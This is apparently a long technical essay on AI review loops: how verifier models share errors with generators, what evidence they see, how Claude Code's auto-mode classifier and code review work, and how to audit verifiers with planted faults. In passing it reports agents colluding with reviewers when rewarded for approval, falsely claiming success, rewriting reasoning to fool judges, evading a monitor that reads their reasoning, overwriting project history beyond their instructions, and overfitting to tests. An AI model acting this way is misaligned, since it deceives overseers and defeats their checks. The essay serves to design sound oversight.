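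Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between jurors' errors in juries made by asking one model the same question several times. The jurors judged which of two responses better followed an instruction, on 419 examples designed to mislead them. The correlation was 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models and 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models, so five votes from a Qwen3 jury provided little more information than one.

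Accuracy hardly changed as the juries grew. With the smallest Qwen3 model, one, three and five votes were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. But this model is a poor example because more independence would have made its jury worse. It was right less than half the time, and five independent votes at that accuracy would produce a correct majority only about 43% of the time. The predictions for all the single-model juries are stronger evidence. A formula that assumed independence typically missed the measured accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, while one that included the correlation missed by 0.8.

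Juries that mixed different models also did worse than expected from independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models together carried about two votes' worth of independent information. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 under the formula for effective votes.

#### A different kind of model

A verifier with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two decision models, which choose among fixed answers and return probabilities without writing text. They compared these with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgements about essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and other work, all of which humans had also rated.

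The decision models' errors were not independent of the language models' errors, despite the different design. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong verdict, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched it, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The Decider differs less from the language models than it appears to, because Perplexity built it by further training a Qwen language model.

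This overlap limits the value of asking a second model only when the first is unsure. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that sent a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model. Even with the best possible uncertainty threshold for each set, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. It saved money, though, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run as the decision model.

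Some of the shared errors may reflect a consistent difference in standards. On most of the sets that used graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than the human raters. The models also used the researchers' version of the scoring instructions, while the humans used the originals. If a human rater applied an unwritten rule, the models' ratings could all differ from the human's in the same way, even if no model misread the work.

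#### Eight models reviewing conference papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) is the most extensive test of a mixed panel. Up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The study followed the whole process of independent reviews, authors' replies, discussion among reviewers and a final decision, and compared the results with the human records.

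Each of the eight models agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans did. But together they scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. The eight models' pooled reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Discussion did not correct the models' shared errors. It brought their scores closer together but no closer to the human ones, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

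Nine models also acted as the senior researcher who makes the final recommendation. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had based their decisions on them, so it doesn't show that the AI reviews led to worse decisions.

The study treats human judgement as the standard, so a sound opinion that the models shared but human reviewers didn't would appear as a correlated error. The main measure of missed weaknesses also gave the models no credit for problems that only they had found. It is a serious possibility that the models were right where the human reviewers weren't, since King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of articles were better than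 reviews by well-paid experts by every measure they could construct.

The two results are compatible, because one excellent AI review may be better than one human review, while seven more AI reviews add less than seven more human reviews would. For a review loop, this favours paying for one good verifier before adding several ordinary ones.

### Testing a particular pair

A model's company and family predict shared errors poorly, so a team choosing a verifier has to test the candidates on its own generator's faults. It can collect the generator's drafts in which people or tests have confirmed a fault, and measure what share of them each candidate approves. A candidate that misses 10% of faults on a public benchmark may miss 30% in these drafts. One that misses 20% in each set would then be the better verifier, despite its worse benchmark score.

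The test needs a fair number of faulty drafts. If a candidate approves 10 of 50, its true false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The drafts should also include faults that escaped earlier checks, since easily detected faults would make every candidate look good. The team would have to repeat the test after replacing either model, because the new model may have trouble with different faults.

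Such a test measures honest mistakes, so a good result doesn't rule out collusion if the loop rewards approval. In Cahyono's experiments, most pairs colluded again even when the newcomer was a different model.

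## What evidence the verifier can see

A verifier from another company can still approve faulty work if everything it knows about the work comes from the generator. Suppose the generator submits the averaging function with a note saying it tested an empty list and got `None`, though it never ran that test. Two very different models that believe the note and approve the function make the same mistake, despite their different blind spots. A second copy of the generator would do better if it ran the function on an empty list and saw the crash.

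A verifier has independent evidence if it can learn that the work is faulty without the generator telling it. This is separate from whether the two models tend to make the same errors. Suppose the generator's note misleads every verifier that reads it in 15% of faulty drafts, and two verifiers each independently miss 20% of the rest. Both will miss 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.04 = 18.4% of the faulty drafts, compared with 4% if no note misled them. Adding more verifiers can't bring the miss rate below 15%. A single verifier that ignored the notes, ran the code and missed 10% of the faulty drafts would do better than any number of verifiers that read the notes.

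An attached record helps only if the generator couldn't have made it up. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format in which agents attach a source to each claim, so an ordinary program can compare a measurement or quotation with the original. The format doesn't protect against a source whose content the agent controls, such as a test log the generator typed itself.

### One agent under three evaluators

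In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent the same and varied what its evaluator could see. The agent edited the sign-up pages of a web application to persuade more visitors to register. In each of six cycles, the agent proposed a change, which the system kept if the evaluator accepted it and undid otherwise.

A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up. The result depended on whether the pages had a clear call to action, how large they were, how many steps registration took and how much text they contained. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before every run the researchers confirmed that the agent could not reach it.

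One evaluator accepted any change that the agent reported as an improvement. Another, a stronger model acting as judge, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the latest edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt included an instruction to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions could put visitors off. The last evaluator accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

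Each evaluator had three runs, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

| | Agent's own report | Strong judge | Simulated sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that were not improvements | 56% | 44% | 0% (by definition) |
| Real improvements rejected | 0% | 38% | 0% |
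| Average sign-ups at the best point (about 33 at the start) | 95 | 100 | 113 |
| Average sign-ups at the end | 77 | 87 | 113 |

Every bad change the judge accepted lowered sign-ups. The judge accepted five of the eight real improvements and four of the ten other changes, so by the earlier formula its approval multiplied the odds of an improvement by about 1.6. With so few verdicts, even that increase could be due to chance.

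The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a new headline section with a list of benefits, but the section made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23. It rejected the removal of a verification step because it thought this would only add unverified users, although the change increased sign-ups by seven. Many businesses would agree with the judge about the verification step. The simulator provided independent evidence only about the number of sign-ups, not their value.

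Park and Choi then set a task whose success could be checked from the files. The pages needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now accepted every change that met an additional requirement and rejected every change that didn't, so it did as well as the outside check. The evaluator that relied on the agent's report still accepted every change, though half of them achieved nothing. On the first task, then, the judge mainly lacked information, because it could work out the size of a page but not how visitors would respond to it.

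The agent benefited from the outside check even without detailed results. In three further runs, it learned only whether each change had passed, not the sign-up figures, and it finished with an average of 110 sign-ups instead of 113.

This is a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent, one judge and a simulator they designed themselves. Different weights for the four features would have produced different error rates. The simulator gave immediate, exact answers, whereas real sign-ups arrive slowly and vary by chance. The researchers originally planned to count only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. Every evaluator would have scored 0% by that measure, because the bad changes all did harm. They disclosed the switch, and the new definition makes more sense, but changing it makes the result weaker confirmation of their prediction.

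The idea came from a live web service whose agent had judged its own progress for six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while the service's visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

### Giving reviewers test results

In software, the nearest equivalent of the simulator is a test suite that the generator didn't write. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests help. Its six reviewers judged 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to fix reported software issues. Of these attempts, 101 had failed the official tests, which the agent never saw.

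Most of the faults were omissions, which are hard to spot by reading. In one case, a setting in the web framework Django was supposed to accept only `True` or `False`. The agent edited the right place, wrote a guard that rejected anything "not in `(True, False)`", and added a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the guard still accepted 1.

A reviewer can work from the generator's own account, from material that the review system has organised without checking, or from checks that the system has run itself. Test output copied from the generator's session counts as part of the generator's account. When the smallest reviewer saw only the changed code, it accepted all nine omissions in an initial set of 32 attempts. No reviewer did best with the full record of the agent's work. Organised but unchecked notes on what might be missing led GPT-4.1 to reject 91% of the faulty attempts,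 but also 86% of the correct ones.

Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers the overall result of the official tests. The table covers the other 122 attempts. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain", which counts here as not rejecting.

| Reviewer | Faulty work rejected, unchecked notes | Faulty work rejected, official results | Correct work rejected, unchecked notes | Correct work rejected, official results |
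|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

The smallest model with the test results was far more accurate than GPT-4.1 without them. The task was easy, though, because the same tests defined which attempts were correct, so the reviewers only had to read the results. Surprisingly, some still got it wrong. On a separate set of correct changes, smaller reviewers sometimes wrote that the tests had failed while citing a passing result. When a test can determine whether a change is correct, a program can apply the result directly, without a model interpreting it.

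Weaker evidence has less effect. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found only a small benefit from showing reviewers a program's output. It also cites a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two models that all tests had passed made no significant difference to their judgements. This isn't necessarily a failing in the models, because a pass on an ordinary test suite is often inconclusive, unlike a pass on the official tests in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

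### What a passed test leaves open

If the only test of the averaging function uses the list 2, 4, 9, the version that crashes on an empty list will pass. Real test suites have similar gaps. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced human changes to open-source projects with versions written by models, ran the projects' tests and then inspected all 212 changes by hand. GPT-4o's versions passed 124 times, but the inspection showed that passing code was not always correct.

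A generator that revises its work in response to tests can also learn to exploit these gaps. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examines repairs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones.

The expected answers in a test can also be wrong, as with the faulty MBPP reference solution. If the program under review has the same defect, the tests give the verifier no independent evidence of it.

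New work seldom comes with official tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write some. They kept a test only if the original, unrepaired code failed it, which suggested that the test targeted the missing behaviour. Among the 121 attempts they could score, 82% of the repairs that failed such a test were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. Each of these percentages is based on at most 22 attempts. About 30% of all attempts that changed any code were correct, so a pass seems to have been almost useless to the reviewer as evidence that a repair was correct.

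Some of these tests were too strict, and others checked too little. Models often write checks that are too strict, as the banking task in *VerifierBench* showed. Errors unrelated to the repair can also mislead a reviewer. During development, one such error led the reviewer to reject four of five correct attempts, so the final system counted an error only if the repair had caused it.

The complete system combined these checks with a small model for undecided cases. It rejected 76% of faulty attempts and 66% of correct ones, and the small model made 19 of the 21 false rejections. Most of the gap between this system and the near-perfect scores in the table therefore comes from cases that no available test could decide.

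A verifier that demands firmer evidence leaves more claims undecided. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers, partly by running the papers' code. Its rate of wrongly marking claims as supported was 6.8%, compared with 15.3% for the coding agent Codex, but it decided only 77.6% of claims, while Codex decided 81.7%. With a more lenient standard of evidence, the system decided 84.7% of claims, but its error rate rose to 10.4%.

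Human inspection does not easily settle questions that tests leave open. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025), developers who assessed the same repairs separately agreed only modestly, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They agreed much more when they all used the same written list of requirements for the repair.

### Whether the verifier should see the generator's reasoning

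A system can also show the verifier the generator's reasoning. The main argument against doing so is that reasoning can persuade a verifier even when the work is bad. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's reasoning, without changing its actions or their results, raised judges' false approvals by up to 90%.

A model's reasoning can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announced success on tasks they had failed. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, did this most often. Its reasoning in these cases averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models, and one of its most distinctive words was "successfully". When GPT-4o judged a coding agent's claims of success, it scored 0.537 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A lightweight trained detector scored 0.953, so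 the runs contained signs of failure that GPT-4o missed. GPT-4o is old, and a current model might notice more.

The generator's own account or reasoning sometimes reveals the fault. Guo and colleagues report that agents' own accounts revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had planted. In the security-certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning identified the harm, but the model went ahead anyway. A verifier that read that reasoning would have found a strong objection in it.

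If a generator's reasoning admits a fault in its work, that admission deserves more weight than a claim that the work is correct, because inventing a fault would not help the generator get approval. A verifier could therefore judge the work and the test results first, then read the reasoning only for faults it had missed. None of these studies tried this method, and it would stop working if training penalized the generator for admitting faults. Park and Choi cite research by Baker and colleagues showing that an agent can learn to get around a monitor that reads its reasoning.

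### The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides instead, and Anthropic chose to hide the agent's reasoning from it. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, much as a generator revises rejected work.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes tool output because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When the company tried including both, the classifier did worse on a set of dangerous actions. When shown only the commands, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions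 through, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

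An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), produced much worse figures. It used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was deliberately ambiguous. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. A model decided which actions were excessive, and humans checked its decisions.

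The tasks were much harder than ordinary use, but they exposed a real gap. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached it. The classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive actions that did reach it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode's classifier with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

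Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic strengthened it mainly by showing it more about the environment, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. The classifier's input now includes whether code is going to a public or private destination and, before a command that could erase unsaved changes, which changes are at risk. The system looks these facts up itself, so they don't depend on the agent's account.

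## Rules for running the loop and settling disputes

A review loop needs rules for what counts as an objection, when to stop and who decides if the two models can't agree, even when the verifier can run the code and see the results. Most of these rules make one failure less likely and another more likely. For example, a low round limit ends disputes the models would never settle, but it also cuts off jobs that needed one more revision.

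### Fixing the criteria before the first draft

If the generator and verifier share a written list of criteria before work starts, the verifier has no basis for asking for `None` in one round and an error message in the next. The list also exposes invented requirements, such as a demand that the averaging function skip words, because no criterion supports them. But a requirement missing from the list stays missing in every round, and contradictory criteria make every draft fail.

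*My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026), a podcaster's account of building software with agents, describes an engineer who sets up the tests before implementation begins. When a result falls short, the engineer adds the missing requirement to the tests and the agent tries again. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that a separate grader with a written rubric raised task success by up to 10 percentage points in Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files. That figure is the best case, and it doesn't separate the rubric's effect from the grader's.

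Criteria can also cover cases that nobody thought of. Osmani recommends property tests, in which a program generates thousands of inputs to look for one that violates a general statement about the code. For the averaging function, the statement could be that the average of a non-empty list lies between its smallest and largest numbers. The program would soon try a list containing only 0, and the version that checks whether the total is zero would fail by returning `None`.

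The generator should not be able to loosen the review criteria. Claude Code's `/ship` command opens a pull request and works through the reviews it receives. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the command won't commit changes to files that set rules for the project or its reviewers, so a person has to commit them.

### What counts as an objection

Requiring every objection to cite a written requirement or a failing input makes false rejections harder to sustain. It may also protect a sound objection from a confident reply, as the revised prompts in *Adversarial Review* suggested. But some real faults are hard to demonstrate. A verifier might suspect that two users who save at the same moment could overwrite each other's data, yet fail to make it happen in a test. Discarding every undemonstrated objection will let such faults through, so it is safer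 to keep these objections as open questions.

Citations also leave the reasoning unchecked. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) has agents write an evidence file for each judgement that no program can make, such as whether a set of tests is enough to establish a requirement. The file lists the agent's inputs and rationale. An ordinary program confirms that the inputs are accurate and forces a new judgement whenever one changes, but it can't check whether the rationale follows from them. Matsakis relies on other agents to reread the rationales later and find what the first agent overlooked.

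A loop can also restrict which objections lead to rejection. Imbue (2026), an AI company, ran a reviewer on 15 tasks whose code already passed every test, and the reviewer raised issues on eight of them. Six were requests for more tests, and two were real problems or potential edge cases. A rule that the verifier must have no comments left would have sent all eight back for revision. Most of the code was as good as before after a model addressed the comments, but Imbue found that such fixes occasionally break working code. Recording minor requests without rejecting the work avoids that risk, but it also lets a lenient verifier pass a serious fault by labeling it minor.

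### A verifier that cannot edit

If the verifier repairs the work itself, the repair gets no independent check. The verifier may also stop examining the original, as Codex did when it replaced programs with its own fixes and ran only those. Keeping the verifier from editing avoids both problems, but it takes more rounds and raises the risk of deadlock when the generator can't make a repair that the verifier could.

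Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, imposed this separation through the prompt. They told their verifier, which checked proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad, to report every problem but not to correct errors or fill gaps. Claude Code's review command normally only reports bugs, but users can add an option that makes it apply the fixes too.

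### A fresh verifier for the final verdict

A verifier with no history can't defer to arguments it never saw. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion once the reward had stopped. But a fresh verifier may reopen questions that the loop has already settled, or raise a new minor objection each time.

A sensible compromise is to give the final verifier the task, the criteria, the current draft and any decisions a person has made, but not the models' arguments with each other. The verifier should also check the exact version that will ship. In Bronsdon's loop, a lead model reruns every check on the final version, because a late fix can break something that passed earlier.

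### Several approvals in a row

Huang and Yang accepted a proof only if it passed five checks out of five. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which ran the same system on other problems, gives the remaining rules. Any failed check sent the proof back for revision and reset the count. A run ended without a solution after ten failures in a row, and no run went beyond 30 rounds.

If verdicts on the same draft were independent, requiring five approvals would affect the two verifiers from the earlier examples very differently. The last column again assumes that 70% of drafts are correct.

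| Verifier and rule | Correct drafts that pass | Faulty drafts that pass | Approved drafts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, one approval | 96% | 75% | 74.9% |
| Lenient, five in a row | 82% | 24% | 88.9% |
| Strict, one approval | 40% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Strict, five in a row | 1% | almost none | almost 100% |

The rule makes the lenient verifier much more useful but the strict one almost unusable, since 99% of correct drafts would fail at least one of its checks and go back for unnecessary revision. Real verdicts are correlated, so the lenient verifier would gain less than the table shows.

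Huang and Yang used two protections against false rejection. An optional step reviewed the verifier's bug report and deleted mistaken complaints. The generator could also disagree with a complaint, and was then instructed to reword the proof to prevent the misunderstanding.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of three models from that year. When the same models each wrote 32 solutions and picked their best, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. The comparison doesn't show how much the five passes contributed, because the system also let the models revise several times and think for much longer. Huang and Yang report that the verifier rarely missed critical errors and sometimes objected to trivial gaps, but they did not measure either rate.

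### Stopping, and what to deliver

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of AI review in a single night. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blog post by a developer who runs a similar loop.

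Three rounds can be too few. The developer's own loop has no limit, and one large pull request "went round after round" while the reviewers kept finding errors in how it handled refunds. Many of these errors were real, though some may have come from the previous round's fixes. A limit of three would have stopped that loop with real faults still in the code. But a higher limit gives the reviewers more chances to approve an unrepaired fault by mistake.

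The round limit matters less than what the system returns on reaching it. Returning the last draft as if it had passed turns every unresolved dispute into an approval. Returning nothing is safe but wastes work that may be correct. Huang and Yang's system can return nothing from one attempt because it runs many independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. In most other work, the best choice is to withhold approval and pass the draft on with its open objections.

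Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* recommends treating reviewers' failure to converge as a reason to stop the loop. In the company's test, AI reviewers all identified the same problem in a piece of code but still disagreed about how to fix it after three rounds. This was a single test by a company that sells security software, but it illustrates a dispute over fixes that more rounds won't resolve.

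### Letting a third party decide

A third model can break a deadlock quickly, but it may share the mistake of whichever model is wrong. It may also have a stake in the answer. In the developer's loop, Claude reviews a change, a model from another company reviews it again, and Claude then decides which of the second model's findings are real, discarding about a quarter of them. The findings Claude accepts are usually ones its own review missed, so a neutral judge would be a better test of whether the discarded findings were false.

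The right third party depends on the dispute. If the models disagree about what the averaging function returns for an empty list, running it settles the question. But when the dispute is about what the function should return, a third model can only add another guess about what the user wants. Bronsdon's lead model decides whether the reviewers' findings are valid but refers judgement calls to a person.

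### One dispute under two sets of rules

Suppose the task mentions only lists of numbers, and the generator submits the guarded averaging function, which meets the task as written. The verifier then finds a list in the project's sample data that contains 2, 4, a blank entry and 9. The blank is empty text, which Python can't add to a number, so the function halts with an error.

Under loose rules, the verifier can reject for any reason, it keeps the whole conversation, and a single approval ends the loop. It rejects the draft because of the blank, and the generator adds a line to skip blanks:

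```
def average(numbers):
    values = [n for n in numbers if n]
    if not values:
        return None
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The verifier runs its list again, gets 5, and approves. But the new line drops every entry that Python treats as false, including 0, so for a list of 0 and 4 the function now returns 4 instead of 2. The verifier has rejected a correct draft and approved a faulty one, and the user never learns that there was a question about blanks.

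Under stricter rules, the generator and verifier agree on two criteria in advance: the function returns the average of any list of numbers, and it returns `None` for an empty list. An objection must cite a criterion and a run that violates it. If the verifier has a run but no criterion, the question goes to a person and the draft stays as it is.

The verifier's run did produce an error, but neither criterion covers blanks. The person receives the guarded draft, the list that caused the error and one question: should the function skip blanks, return `None` or stop with an error? The person may know that blanks should never reach the function. In that case, the fault is in the code that loads the data, and the draft was right. If the person wants the function to skip blanks, that becomes a third criterion. The generator may then write the same faulty line, but testing the first criterion on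 lists containing 0 would catch it.

The stricter rules take some of the person's time and delay a function that already met the requirements of its written task. They would also be impractical if the verifier found something outside the criteria in every draft.

### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code itself. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe the layers of checks that each change goes through:

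- Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
- On every pull request, automated tests must pass. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security problems. Unresolved findings block the change.
- A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one person or two.
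- The tests run again on the newest version of the whole program with the change applied.
- Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a faulty change.

The team aims for most changes to need at most one person, who can be the author, without more incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo).

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If those figures were exactly double and exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The falling share suggests that the faster pace did not make the average change worse, but it doesn't measure the reviewer's false acceptance rate. The share leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and may leave out those that the team handled by switching a feature off or writing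 a further fix. The models that write the code probably also improved over those months, which would have reduced reverts with any review process.

#### The objection that every reviewer is Claude

The developer's main criticism of this process is that the agents that search for bugs, vote and check security are all Claude, so their votes aren't independent. In the developer's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company succeeded.

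Logs from September and October 2026 contain 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of these bugs counted a refund twice, and another let a user read someone else's files.

As paddo acknowledges, these numbers are rough. The 29 reviews cover only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews are of a single pull request. Claude had reviewed at a medium effort setting, and some of the code changed between the two reviews. The logs also don't include a second review by Claude, which would be the most useful comparison, because a second review by any model might have found some of the bugs.

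Anthropic's process includes checks that don't depend on Claude's judgement, such as the automated tests, the trial by employees and the human approvals. These can still catch a fault that every Claude reviewer misses. The objection is strongest for faults they are unlikely to catch, such as a security hole that nobody triggers by accident. For those faults, a second model is a cheap addition, provided something checks its findings.

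### Testing a live verifier with planted faults

A team can estimate a live verifier's two error rates by adding known-good drafts and drafts with planted faults to the ones it normally reviews. For example, the team could take an approved averaging function, remove the guard for empty lists, and submit the result like any other draft. The system must intercept these test drafts after the verdict so that a planted fault never ships.

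If the verifier's false acceptance rate is *a*, the chance that it approves none of *n* planted faults is (1 − *a*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, a verifier that approves none of them therefore has a false acceptance rate of at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If the verifier approves none of 60 faults, the upper limit on its true rate of approving faults is 4.9%. With 20 faults the limit is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If the verifier approves 3 of the 60, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

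Estimating the false rejection rate usually takes a larger sample because the rate is seldom close to zero. If the verifier rejects 6 of 60 good drafts, the true rate could be from about 4% to 20%. If it rejects 20 of 200, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%. A team that can run only a small test might start with 60 planted faults and 60 good drafts, which is enough to detect a verifier that rubber-stamps drafts or rejects half of the good ones.

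These calculations assume that the faults are separate and representative. Sixty versions of the empty-list crash test little more than one version would. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, as Mahmud's artificial bugs were.

The difference can be large. Suppose a verifier approves 80% of live drafts, rejects 10% of good ones and approves none of 60 planted faults. The test allows a false acceptance rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, the earlier correction for leniency implies that 88% of drafts are correct and 0.7% of approved work is faulty. If real faults are subtler than the planted ones and the verifier approves 30% of them, 6% of approved work is faulty.

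Past failures make better test cases because they were missed once already. Anthropic turns every incident into a test for its reviewer and says it keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score rises. The test set also needs examples of good work, because a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every past incident.

### Who chooses and rewards the verifier

A well-designed check can still fail if the party under review controls the reviewer's income. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true emissions were higher.

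For two years, a randomly selected group of plants had auditors assigned to them at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. These auditors falsely reported plants as compliant about 80% less often than auditors under the old system, and the plants reduced their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much the random assignment or the central payment achieved alone.

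The trial supports Tirole's point that a supervisor becomes useful again when the owner has another way to observe quality. A similar conflict can arise with AI verifiers, even though they collect no fees, if a team measured on how much it ships can pick whichever verifier approves most, or if training rewards the verifier for approving. In the equivalent reform, someone outside the team would choose the verifier, keep its reward independent of the verdict, and repeat a random sample of its checks. Scoring the verifier on both work with planted faults and good work would correspond to the payment for accuracy.

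### Whether a person at the end restores the check

Companies are letting AI make more of the final decisions about code changes. Anthropic left approval to people when it announced its code reviewer in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* in March 2026. By November it was beta testing an agent that approves changes. The hosting company Vercel merges 58% of the pull requests in its largest code repository without human review. A classifier labels each change as high or low risk and quotes the lines that support the label, and a person reviews every high-risk change. The classifier reads the title and description of the change as well as the code, so a misleading description might help a risky change avoid human review.

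A person who reviews the work may become less careful with practice. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for signs of this in 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests from January to July 2025. For 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten, they compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, with 52% of reviewers approving more often and 28% less often.

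The increase could reflect habituation, but the agents may also have improved over those seven months, or reviewers may have learned which kinds of change were safe. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the approved changes were correct, so they can't tell these explanations apart. The reviewers' comments did not become less specific or less varied in vocabulary, which is weak evidence against a loss of care. But a reviewer who had stopped reading would probably approve without commenting, which leaves no text to analyse.

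People also pay little attention from the start when nearly everything they see is harmless, as in Anthropic's test of permission requests. A person who approves a long stream of changes is therefore unlikely to make up for a weak verifier. People are more useful when they receive a few disputed cases with a specific question attached, as in the dispute over blanks, because they can supply knowledge of what the user wants, which the models lack. Teams can also plant faults among the changes to check whether reviewers are still reading them.
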